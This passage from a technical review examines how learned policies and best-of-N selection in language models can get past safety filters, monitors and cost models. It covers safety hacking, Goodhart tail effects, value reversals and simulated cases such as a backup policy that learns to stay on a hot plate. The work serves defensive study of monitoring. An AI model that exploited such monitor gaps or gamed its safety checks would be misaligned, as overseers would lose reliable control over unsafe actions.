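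The right-hand column shows how much the risk depends on the reward condition. A moderate search raises the risk because the unsafe plan is still one of the best it finds. A longer search almost always finds a better plan, and the risk falls well below its starting level. So more optimization makes this planner more dangerous only if the highest-reward plans are unsafe.

Reinforcement learning makes choices more likely when they have received more reward, usually without drawing a batch of plans and keeping the best. If each round of training raised the odds of the unsafe plan against all the others by 10 per cent, a plan that started at odds of 1 to 980 would become more likely than not in the 73rd round.

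### Safety hacking in language models

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the same kind of selection in language models. Their system samples N responses to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response that a learned reward model scores highest. They define safety hacking as returning a response that passes the filter but violates the true safety criterion. Under this definition, the model that writes the responses need not intend the violation.

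They divide the problem into contamination, the unsafe material the filter lets through, and amplification, the further increase from picking the highest-scoring response. Their simplest example has one safe response and one unsafe response, with probabilities 1 − ε and ε. Both pass the filter, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. With N samples, the chance of returning the unsafe response is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for the 981 plans. If ε is 0.001, about 3,000 samples raise that chance to 95 per cent. The average errors of the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero with ε, so an engineer who checked only averages could find both models nearly perfect.

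Unlike in the example, unsafe responses don't have to score higher every time for optimization to favour them. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates that passed had a true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the safe ones. But the reward model's random error had a standard deviation of 1.0 on the unsafe candidates and 0.2 on the safe ones, so its largest overestimates were nearly all of unsafe candidates. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3 per cent with one sample to 99.96 per cent with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. The unsafe share showed no such rise when selections were made at random from the approved candidates.

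The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 test prompts, drawn from three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was used to label which were unsafe. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent with one sample to 13.4 per cent with 256.

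The rate of unsafe responses rose because they more often outscored safe responses that had also passed the filter. These cases accounted for 11.7 percentage points at 256 samples. In the other 1.6 points, the system returned an unsafe response because no safe one had passed the filter, which became less common with more samples.

The most informative test replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses, filter and classifier. With Skywork, the unsafe share fell from 9.1 to 6.8 per cent as the number of samples increased. The filter's errors were identical in both runs, so the difference must come from how the reward models ranked the responses. This is good evidence that a monitor's error rate is not enough to predict the harm. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between the two reward models.

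Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling as a remedy. The system picks an approved response at random, with weights that rise with the score, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. It first clips the scores to a range of width R, and a parameter β controls how steeply the weights rise. Their proof implies that no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it would be under a random choice among approved responses. If R equals β, the risk in the 981-plan example stays below about 0.2 per cent however many plans the planner draws. Other limits on how far a policy can depart from a reference policy rely on the same principle.

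The remedy gives up some reward and does not remove the contamination. It can also do worse than plain selection when the ranking favours safe responses. With Skywork and 256 samples, for example, it returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for plain selection.

The theory covers independent samples that the system filters once and ranks once. In reinforcement learning, later attempts depend on how earlier ones scored. Wachi and colleagues think this feedback may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but their results don't show this.

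### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized. In the planning example, the measure is "highest reward among approved plans", which stands in for "best safe plan".

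The law is too sweeping, since selecting responses with Skywork made them safer. Whether heavy selection ruins a measure depends largely on the tails of its error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

A useful way to see this is as a race. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest score among a model's correct answers with the highest score among its wrong ones. With only two samples, selection helps if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. With very many samples, the winner is the group whose scores reach further into the upper tail. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, wrong answers eventually win whenever their scores are more spread out, however low their average. The lead changes hands at roughly

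n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, that happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it happens at about 3,000. Safe and unsafe plans behind a monitor compete in the same way, so an engineer who tested the second system with a few dozen samples would see only improvement.

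Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as the sum of a true value and an error, so an extremely high score can come from either. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, large errors are common enough to account for nearly all extreme scores. Kwa et al. prove that in this case, under some further conditions, the average true value of the options above a threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. A penalty for departing from the reference policy does not rule this out. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, selection still raises the true value, and does so without limit if the true value has no upper bound. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes a related point about language models, warning that rare, extreme scores can dominate the selection.

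*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the cases for a true reward with an upper limit. The first three rows of the table assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

| Error in the score | True reward of the selected option as N grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian (a bell curve) | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (tails fall exponentially) | Levels off above the average |
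| Student-t (heavy tails) | Eventually returns to the average |
| Gaussian, but widest for bad options | Can end up below the average |

The last row is the most relevant to safety monitors. A false acceptance is by definition an error about an unsafe plan, so a monitor's errors cannot be independent of whether the plan is safe. This violates an assumption that the most reassuring results depend on.

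Majka and El-Mhamdi consider cases where the true value and the error are not independent. If both follow bell curves and the true value varies more than the error, selection still raises the true value. But in another example they construct, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and selection pushes the true value towards its minimum. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, this factor is 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. Because the true value falls further when the tail is lighter, checking that an error has light tails is not enough.

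Tests on real reward models have been fairly encouraging so far. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two models were broadly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few failures in the upper tail, all in code generation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N selection avoids the most severe form of the failure for a broad class of scores, because the highest score it can reach grows only as a power of log N. However, an unsafe option can still have the highest score.

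Gui and colleagues withheld information from a reward model, much as the monitor lacks friction data, but the missing information was not enough to explain the resulting drop in accuracy. They gave the model, called Tulu, answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Selection worked best with 4 samples, and by 256 the share of correct answers had dropped by 6 percentage points. With the questions included, there was no statistically supported drop. The drop also nearly disappeared when they kept the usual format and only masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing information.

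Small tests cannot rule out failures in a larger search. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N, the number of responses sampled per prompt, approaches 1/δ. Their 65 combinations used 32 responses per prompt, so a defect in the top 0.1 per cent would have been almost undetectable. They recommend using labelled outcomes to choose a cap on N, checking the cap on separate data, and never assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the largest N tested.

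*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The first claim is well supported for searches larger than any engineers have tested. The second is weaker, because the outcome depends on the tails and on how errors relate to true value, and most reward models tested so far have held up. The evidence supports capping optimization at the tested range more directly than it supports a general limit.

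### When the cost model misses the harm

Penalizing a policy for harm may not prevent exploitation if the learner relies on a model to predict that harm. Many safe-learning methods use an adjustable penalty. The learner maximizes reward minus β times a measure of harm, and the method raises β whenever that measure exceeds a limit. However large β becomes, it cannot make the learner avoid a harm that the model leaves out.

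Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove this with an example that has only two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the permitted cost is 0. The harm is rare and never appeared in the data used to train the cost model, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The learner then values the safe action at 0 and the unsafe action at

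1 − β × 0 = 1,

whatever β is. It chooses the unsafe action. The method measures the real cost, finds it above the limit and raises β, but the comparison between the actions stays the same. The price grows without limit and the policy never improves.

Even a very inaccurate prediction would have been enough here if it distinguished the two actions. If the cost model had predicted 0.01 for the unsafe action, the learner would have switched once β passed 100. The penalty for interventions in the wet-lane example also fails because it doesn't distinguish the two lanes.

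Penalizing cost can work well when the cost model does cover the harm. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of simulated soldiers in StarCraft, with eight on each side. The cost was the number of soldiers lost, or 8 if the team failed to defeat the enemy. With a penalty weight of 0, the average cost was 5.28 and the team won 63 per cent of its battles. With a weight of 1, the cost fell to 1.75 and the team won 97 per cent. With a weight of 5, the soldiers avoided combat and won no battles, so the cost rose to 8. Engineers can't safely make up for a poor cost model by setting a very high penalty weight.

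The cost models in these experiments predicted less cost than the policy incurred in 17 of 18 runs. In the two settings for which Shmueli and Shperberg give averages, the shortfall was about a third. A uniform shortfall does little damage in their method, which compares actions by relative cost. A missed harm does more damage because it removes the difference in predicted cost between the actions. Biased estimates of cumulative cost are also one reason why off-policy methods break their safety limits, according to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026).

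### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

The examples so far start from a known error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how often an error in a model of the environment can mislead an optimizer. The paper compares two models of the transition probabilities. One can represent the real environment, and the other can represent an engineer's approximation of it.

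Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real environment, and J′(π) its expected return in the approximate model. The paper calls the pair of models exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

The first policy is better in reality, but the second is better in the model. This is a value inversion, or reversal. It depends only on how the two policies rank, so it can exist even if nobody ever trains a policy.

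The wet lane example gives a reversal if the reward penalizes collisions heavily enough. Suppose again that preferring the wet lane gains one unit per trip, and that each collision subtracts 2,000 units. In the monitor's model, the braking always works, so the driver that prefers the wet lane earns one unit per trip more than the reference driver. In reality, its 85 extra collisions lower its reward by an average of 1.7 units per trip, so it earns 0.7 units per trip less than the reference driver.

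The main theorem is that such reversals are almost unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. A set of policies always contains a reversal if it contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it by small enough amounts. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that neither model gives every policy the same return, and that the two models rank some policies differently.

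The proof considers small changes to the policy. In each model, some direction of change increases the return fastest. If these directions differ between the models, some change raises the return in one and lowers it in the other. A small step in that direction and one in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the directions instead agree throughout the open set, they must agree everywhere, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The models would then rank all policies identically, which the theorem has ruled out.

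The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, meaning all those whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite list of policies there may be no reversal, but the paper leaves open which conditions guarantee that two models can differ without a reversal.

### The safe horizon

Some reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also considers a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in the real environment and the other is better by more than ε in the model. Large reversals are avoidable if the model is accurate enough and the agent does not plan too far ahead.

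Two quantities determine the limit. The first is the model's error δ, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Here δ is the largest such distance for any state and action. The other is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to an agent with discount factor γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

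H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about tenfold. For a controller that acts ten times a second, the horizon grows from about one second to about ten.

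The formula comes from a bound on how far the model can misjudge a single policy. With an effective horizon h, the real and predicted returns differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. A reversal larger than ε requires the model's errors on the two policies to total more than 2ε, so it cannot occur if B is at most ε. Errors accumulate quickly beyond the safe horizon. With the same δ and a horizon of 101 steps, B is 50.5, half of the highest possible return.

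A two-button machine shows that the limit is exact. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. One button is harmless, and the other has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine each time it is pressed. The engineer's model has the buttons the wrong way round. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, always pressing the harmless button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10. The model reverses these values, so it undervalues the harmless button by exactly 1 and overvalues the other by exactly 1.

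Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, a single gap can make the guarantee useless. When the car brakes in the wet lane, the monitor's model predicts the wrong speed for the next step. If the model's speed steps are fine enough to distinguish the predicted speed from the actual one, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is then only 2 steps, however accurate the model is on dry roads.

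### How much this proves about monitors

A reversal can be too small to cause harm. The main theorem counts even a difference of a millionth of a unit as a reversal, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety. The safe horizon takes the size of reversals into account, but it is a worst-case limit. Beyond it, some pairs of models can have large reversals, but a given pair may have none.

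The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a reversal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the effect of reward errors on training depends on the starting policy and the learning updates as well as on the errors. Some errors can even help. For example, a reward that scores mediocre outputs too low can speed up a policy's improvement by steering it away from them. A gap may also lie somewhere the policy never visits during training. The result for near-optimal policies weakens this objection, because it shows that reversals occur among the policies a successful learner might end up with, but it doesn't show which of those policies training would reach.

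The term "model exploitation" comes from research on agents that plan or train inside a learned model, where a wrong prediction directly changes the return the agent maximizes. A monitored policy, by contrast, usually trains on rewards from the environment itself, and the monitor's model only determines which actions the monitor allows. An error in that model then matters when it changes one of the monitor's decisions.

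The theorem applies more directly to safety if the reward is 1 for every step without a violation. A reversal then means that the model ranks the more dangerous of two policies as safer. But most monitors compare a predicted risk with a threshold instead of ranking policies, so a reversal between two policies that are both far below the threshold doesn't change the monitor's output.

A monitor can also fail when its model ranks every pair of policies correctly. Suppose the model predicts exactly half the true risk in every case. A monitor with a threshold of 5 per cent will then approve an action whose true risk is 8 per cent, because the model predicts 4 per cent.

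## Cases from runtime assurance and shielded reinforcement learning

To show that a policy exploits a monitor, an experimenter has to train the policy with the monitor running and compare it with a reference policy behind the same monitor. Few published studies do both. Many more report that a monitor failed on a learned policy, and the causes of those failures vary.

### A simulated car at five stages of training

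*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether a monitor's coverage stays the same while the learned driver it is paired with keeps learning. If it did, engineers would have to measure coverage only once. They would like to measure coverage and the rate of dangerous situations separately, because that takes much less driving than counting the crashes that remain.

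Researchers trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source city-driving simulator, and saved a copy at each of five stages of training. The network handled the whole task, from perception to motion control. The safety monitor was conventional software with no learned parts. It used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching anything in front of it. If the remaining distance was too short for that speed, the monitor applied the brakes.

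Each copy drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each copy first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the crash would have wrongly counted as averted.

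| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default traffic** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, monitor off | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crashes per km, monitor on | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, monitor off | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
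| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km, monitor on | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5 in default traffic, the crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. Coverage also fell, from 0.76 to 0.57, so the car with its monitor crashed about as often at stage 5 as at stage 2. With twice as many vehicles and no monitor, the stage 5 driver crashed 26 per cent less than the stage 2 driver. With the monitor, it crashed 18 per cent more.

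An engineer who had measured coverage only at stage 2 would have underestimated the crash rate of the stage 5 driver and its monitor. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the predicted rate would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 per cent below the simulated car's actual rate of 0.174.

Like the more skilful driver in the wet-lane example, the later driver avoided many of the situations that the monitor used to handle. With twice as many vehicles, the crashes that the monitor averted fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre. But the crashes that it failed to avert rose from 0.17 to 0.20, so the later driver must also have got into more situations that the monitor could not handle.

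That alone is not exploitation. The best-supported category is coverage loss, because the study gives no evidence that entering the gap earned reward. The monitor ran only in the replays, not in training. During training, the network received the same penalty for a crash that the monitor would have prevented as for one that it would have missed, so the network gained nothing by trading one kind for the other. A rewarded habit such as driving faster could still have defeated the monitor by chance, much as the wet lane does, but Terrosi and colleagues do not report speeds or the types of crash that the monitor missed.

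The figures come from one training run of a very poor driver. Without the monitor, it crashed about once every three and a half kilometres, even at stage 5 in default traffic. The monitor also could not cause a crash in this set-up, though sudden braking on a real road can lead to a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is.

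### A filter calibrated on a different policy

In the car study, the monitor stayed the same while the hazards changed. A change of policy can also make the monitor's model less accurate. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports this effect in simulated drones, running robots and a cart that balances a pole.

Their filter describes each safety limit by a number h, which is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side. For a drone with a minimum altitude, h could be its height above that altitude. At every step, the filter requires

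h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, the drone may lose at most half of its remaining height above the limit in one step. Control engineers call h a control barrier function. When a proposed action would break the condition, the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies it.

To predict the next state, the filter uses a Koopman model, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Such a model describes the system with many more quantities than its state contains, chosen so that a linear equation predicts them fairly well:

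z′ ≈ Az + Bu.

Here z is the longer description, z′ is its value one step later, u is the action, and A and B are matrices fitted to recorded data. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a computer can find the closest permitted action in less than a millisecond.

The model is approximate, so the filter tightens its condition by a safety margin. Kushwaha and Biron measured the model's errors on recordings not used to fit it, and set the margin to cover 95 per cent of those errors. Margin coverage is the share of steps on which the error stays within the margin, and is separate from the monitor's coverage.

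The recordings came from a data-collecting policy. Margin coverage stayed close to 0.95 on new episodes of that policy, but ranged from 0.003 to 0.95 on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The median was 0.31 for drones following a path in three dimensions. On two other drone tasks, margin coverage was generally lower the further a policy's actions were from those of the data-collecting policy.

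### Why the margin failed

Kushwaha and Biron traced the failure to the recorded data. The policy that collected it was a trained controller with a little random noise added to its actions. With typical settings, the noise accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the actions, and the rest followed from the state. If a drone speeds up its motors only when it is sinking, the effect of the motors can't be separated from the effect of sinking in the data. In one fitted model, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37, +352, +92 and −238 per cent, so the last motor's effect was in the wrong direction. The model still predicted well when the motors were used in their usual combination.

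Collecting new data with much stronger noise raised the median margin coverage on the drone tasks to between 0.88 and 0.96. Enlarging the old model's margin was a poor substitute because covering the errors on a very different policy required a margin 5 to 13 times as large, which on one task exceeded the largest correction the motors could make in a single step. Shields computed from point estimates of transition probabilities are vulnerable to the same kind of error.

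Kushwaha and Biron had reported better results in earlier versions of the study, including a 96.8 per cent reduction in violations on a drone task. They later audited the work and found that the benchmark had started some episodes outside the drone's tilt limit. The drone's assigned path also exceeded the speed limit on 41 per cent of its steps. They corrected both problems, repeated every experiment and replaced the earlier versions. They also withdrew some claims, including the claim that the margin predicts how well the filter will work.

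### Where the model's errors caused harm

An error larger than the margin causes harm only when the system is close to a limit. In the corrected study, the drones trained with the filter using SAC, an off-policy algorithm, came close to a protected limit on at most 3 per cent of their steps and never broke one under normal conditions. Two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, had to stay below a speed limit and were close to it on 69 and 99 per cent of their steps, respectively.

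The running robots came closest to exploitation in the study. They trained with the filter on and earned more reward for running faster. Even with the better recordings, median margin coverage was only 0.64 for Walker and 0.53 for HalfCheetah. With the margin fixed at its calibrated size, Walker broke the speed limit on 31.9 per cent of its steps and HalfCheetah on 72.3 per cent. When Kushwaha and Biron let the margin grow during training in response to the model's errors, these figures fell to 2.4 and 0.0 per cent.

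That contrast is good evidence that an inadequate margin let the robots run too fast. It does not show how much of the speeding came from training, because no reference policy was tested with the same fixed margin. Some violations may have a different cause, since the filter relaxes its condition when no available action can meet it.

On the three-dimensional path-following task, agents trained with the filter never broke the only limit it protected, a minimum altitude, but they broke limits on speed, angle or rotation on 12.6 per cent of their steps. Agents trained by the same algorithm without a filter broke some limit on 12.2 per cent of their steps. That difference is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so the result does not show that training with the filter shifted violations to the limits it did not check.

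Leaving out the other limits is a specification error. The violations count as accidents because training with the filter did not measurably increase them. When Kushwaha and Biron also penalized the agents for breaking any limit, the violation rate fell to 0.0 per cent and the return fell from 213 to 204.

The cart agents show some reliance on the filter. They almost always kept within their limits with it on, but without it they broke a limit in 29.5 per cent of episodes when they had to keep the cart in place and in 15.3 per cent when they had to follow a path. Without the filter, the drones broke a limit in at most 2.1 per cent of episodes on any task. All these agents had trained with a penalty for interventions, so the penalty did not remove reliance everywhere.

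Without that penalty, the filter stopped the cart agent from learning at all in 4 of 10 runs. In one failed run, it turned 55 per cent of the possible actions into the same executed action. The agent's estimate of future reward was then nearly the same whatever it proposed, so it had no direction in which to improve. All four failed runs recovered once Kushwaha and Biron added the penalty. Oh and colleagues proved that the best safe return is still available behind a perfect filter, but a particular training method may fail to reach it.

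### A certificate for the policy and filter together

A margin that covers 95 per cent of single-step errors gives little assurance about a whole episode, which may have hundreds of steps. With the data they had, Kushwaha and Biron would have needed an infinite margin to extend the guarantee to every step. The guarantee would also have relied on the false assumption that the trained policy produces the same kind of errors as the policy used to collect the data.

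They therefore test the trained policy and the filter as one system. Before the test, the engineer chooses

- the acceptable risk α that an episode is unsafe
- the acceptable chance δ of issuing a wrong certificate
- the number n of test episodes for each margin
- a list of margins to try, usually from largest to smallest.

The engineer then freezes the policy, runs n new episodes with the first margin and counts the unsafe ones. If there are k of them, the margin passes when

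P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the probability that a system with a risk of exactly α would have k or fewer unsafe episodes. If a margin passes, the engineer tests the next one on new episodes. The procedure stops at the first failure, and the certificate covers the last margin that passed.

When α and δ are both 0.05, a margin passes if at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe. If none are unsafe, 59 episodes are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

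The chance of certifying a margin whose true risk exceeds α is at most δ, however long the list is. To make that mistake, the procedure has to certify the first margin on the list that is too risky, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof requires independent test episodes, but it holds even if the filter's model is completely wrong.

Kushwaha and Biron certified 68 of 80 policies at these settings. None of the 68 was unsafe in more than 4 per cent of a further 200 episodes. The running robots' returns fell sharply, however. Certified margins cut the share of episodes in which Walker exceeded its speed limit at least once from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but its average return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because it ran more slowly.

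This test would count harm from exploitation as well as from accidents, because it runs the trained policy itself and counts violations regardless of their cause. But the certificate lapses once anyone trains the policy further, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test. Making the three-dimensional drones 5 per cent heavier, for instance, made every episode violate the altitude limit. The test also counts only the harms that the engineer has listed. All five SAC policies from the path-following task received certificates, even though such policies broke unlisted limits on 12.6 per cent of their steps.

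### Hidden unsafe states and missing data

A monitor's designers may know that its rules are incomplete without knowing where the gaps are. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) use the term "hidden unsafe states" for states that a monitor's constraints wrongly classify as safe. They list unexpected changes in the environment and damage to the system as possible causes.

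Their example is a controller that balances a bar by pushing it left or right. The bar is 1 metre long and weighs 2 kilograms, and the push is only 2 newtons. If the push acts through the bar's centre, it can hold the bar at an angle θ from upright only when

tan θ ≤ 2 / (2 × 9.8),

which limits θ to about 5.8 degrees. Suppose a monitor raised an alarm only at 10 degrees. It would accept a motionless bar at 8 degrees, although the controller could no longer stop it from falling.

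Ro and colleagues added a second learned component, a safety estimator, which learns from the monitor to recognise hidden unsafe states and blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. The estimator reduced violations by 37 per cent, and the controller learned faster. They had not yet found a way to ensure that the estimator identifies every unsafe state.

The missed violations are best classed as accidents. The controller learned with the imperfect monitor in place, so it could in principle have learned to exploit the monitor's errors, but there is no sign of this in the results. A balancing task also gives a controller little incentive to reach states from which the bar will fall.

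A monitor can also fail to detect unsafe states because it learned from limited data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies filters built on a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. In one example, the recordings never showed a car entering a certain obstacle. When the model had to predict that event, the imagined car jumped out of the obstacle to a safe position. A filter that relied on this prediction would have approved the collision.

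One experiment tested safety filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm's policy failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 trials without a filter and in 30 per cent with an ordinary world-model filter. A filter that also treated high uncertainty in the model as a danger reduced failures to 20 per cent. However, it intervened 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter, and left 8 per cent of trials unfinished, compared with 1 per cent.

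Seo and colleagues added the filters after training the arm's policy. The policy therefore could not adapt to either filter, and the remaining failures were accidents too.

### A backup policy that avoids visible failure

The clearest documented exploitation involves a monitor's own backup policy. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used filters that learn both when and how to intervene. The backup policy trains entirely inside a world model, where it learns to keep the predicted state as far from failure as possible. It therefore has no information about anything important that the model omits.

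In a simulation, a small vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. An ordinary colour camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. Kim and colleagues trained a world model on images from this camera, taken from 4,000 random trajectories. In that model, failure appears when the vehicle leaves, and staying on the plate looks safe, so the backup policy learned to stay and the vehicle overheated.

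They then repeated the training with an infrared camera that showed the vehicle's heat directly, and the backup policy accelerated off the plate. The task and training method were the same, so the missing information explains the difference. The run without the camera meets both conditions for exploitation, because optimization led the backup policy into the gap and did so because predicted safety was highest there. The policy was maximizing the monitor's own estimate, so the error in that estimate was part of its training objective.

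Ordinary accuracy figures gave little warning. On random trajectories, the colour model correctly predicted safety or failure in about 90 per cent of cases and the infrared model in about 96 per cent, while both wrongly predicted safety in 1.2 per cent. Measuring how much the images revealed about safety distinguished the models much better. The colour images resolved an estimated 18 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the vehicle was safe, and the infrared images resolved 91 per cent.

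A test with a real robot arm gave a similar result. The arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The backup policy failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but lifted it every time with colour and infrared cameras. A version that had learned to predict infrared images in training also lifted it every time, using only the colour camera during the trials.

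The hardware result is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a backup policy that had learned nothing useful might also have left the pan where it was. But in one recorded example, the colour-only model incorrectly predicted whether lifting the pan would cause a failure, an error that would favour holding still. The main controller held the pan in place and had not been trained against the filter.

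Similar errors can affect other learned backups. In the block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues found that the ordinary filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and then proposed unsafe actions itself. A backup optimized inside an imperfect model may not be as trustworthy as the Simplex design requires.

Kim and colleagues also tested a case in which the controller had learned only from recorded movements. A robot tilted an opaque bottle, and a camera could not show whether it contained rice. The colour-only model gave too low a probability to many movements that spilled rice. The controller had never trained with the monitor, so these errors did not result from it learning to exploit the monitor.

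To correct for them, Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and lowered the filter's risk threshold until it would approve only about 12 per cent of such movements. In new trials, the robot spilled rice from 14 per cent of full bottles. A filter with a touch sensor had the same spill rate after its own calibration, but it stopped the robot in only 40 per cent of trials with an empty bottle, compared with 82 per cent for the colour-only filter.

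*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains this trade-off. A filter can distinguish two states only if its internal descriptions of them differ. If a safe state and an unsafe one share a description, the filter has to approve both or refuse both. Refusing both excludes the safe state, just as assuming that both lanes are wet in the braking example excludes actions that would be safe in a dry lane.

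### Errors of timing

Monitors check their surroundings at intervals, and a hazard can arise between two checks. The simulated car in CARLA had a top speed of 50 km/h, and the simulation ran at ten steps per second, so the car could travel 1.4 metres in one step. Its monitor needed two scans to estimate an object's speed.

Kushwaha and Biron tested a related problem by delaying every action by one step, which their filter's model did not include. Even with a much more accurate physical model in the filter, which also omitted the delay, the cart agents broke a protected limit in 93 per cent of episodes on one task and in every episode on the other. Three kinds of agent without a filter were unsafe in 77 to 100 per cent of episodes under the same delay. None of the agents had trained with the delay, so they had not learned to exploit it.

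A monitor can also look too few steps ahead. In another task, a robot ran along a corridor and had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter checked only the next step, by which time it could be too late to turn. For agents trained with the filter, 26 per cent of episodes were unsafe, and a margin eight times larger did not make any of the agents certifiable. For agents trained by the same algorithm without the filter, the figure was 67 per cent, so this comparison gives no evidence that training with the filter increased the harm.

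A policy could in principle learn to make a dangerous movement between two checks, when the monitor cannot respond, but none of these studies reports a policy that did.

### How few cases show exploitation

The studies differ in whether they could have revealed exploitation at all. The table gives the comparison that each case offers for that purpose.

| Case | Did the policy train against the monitor? | Comparison available | Best-supported category |
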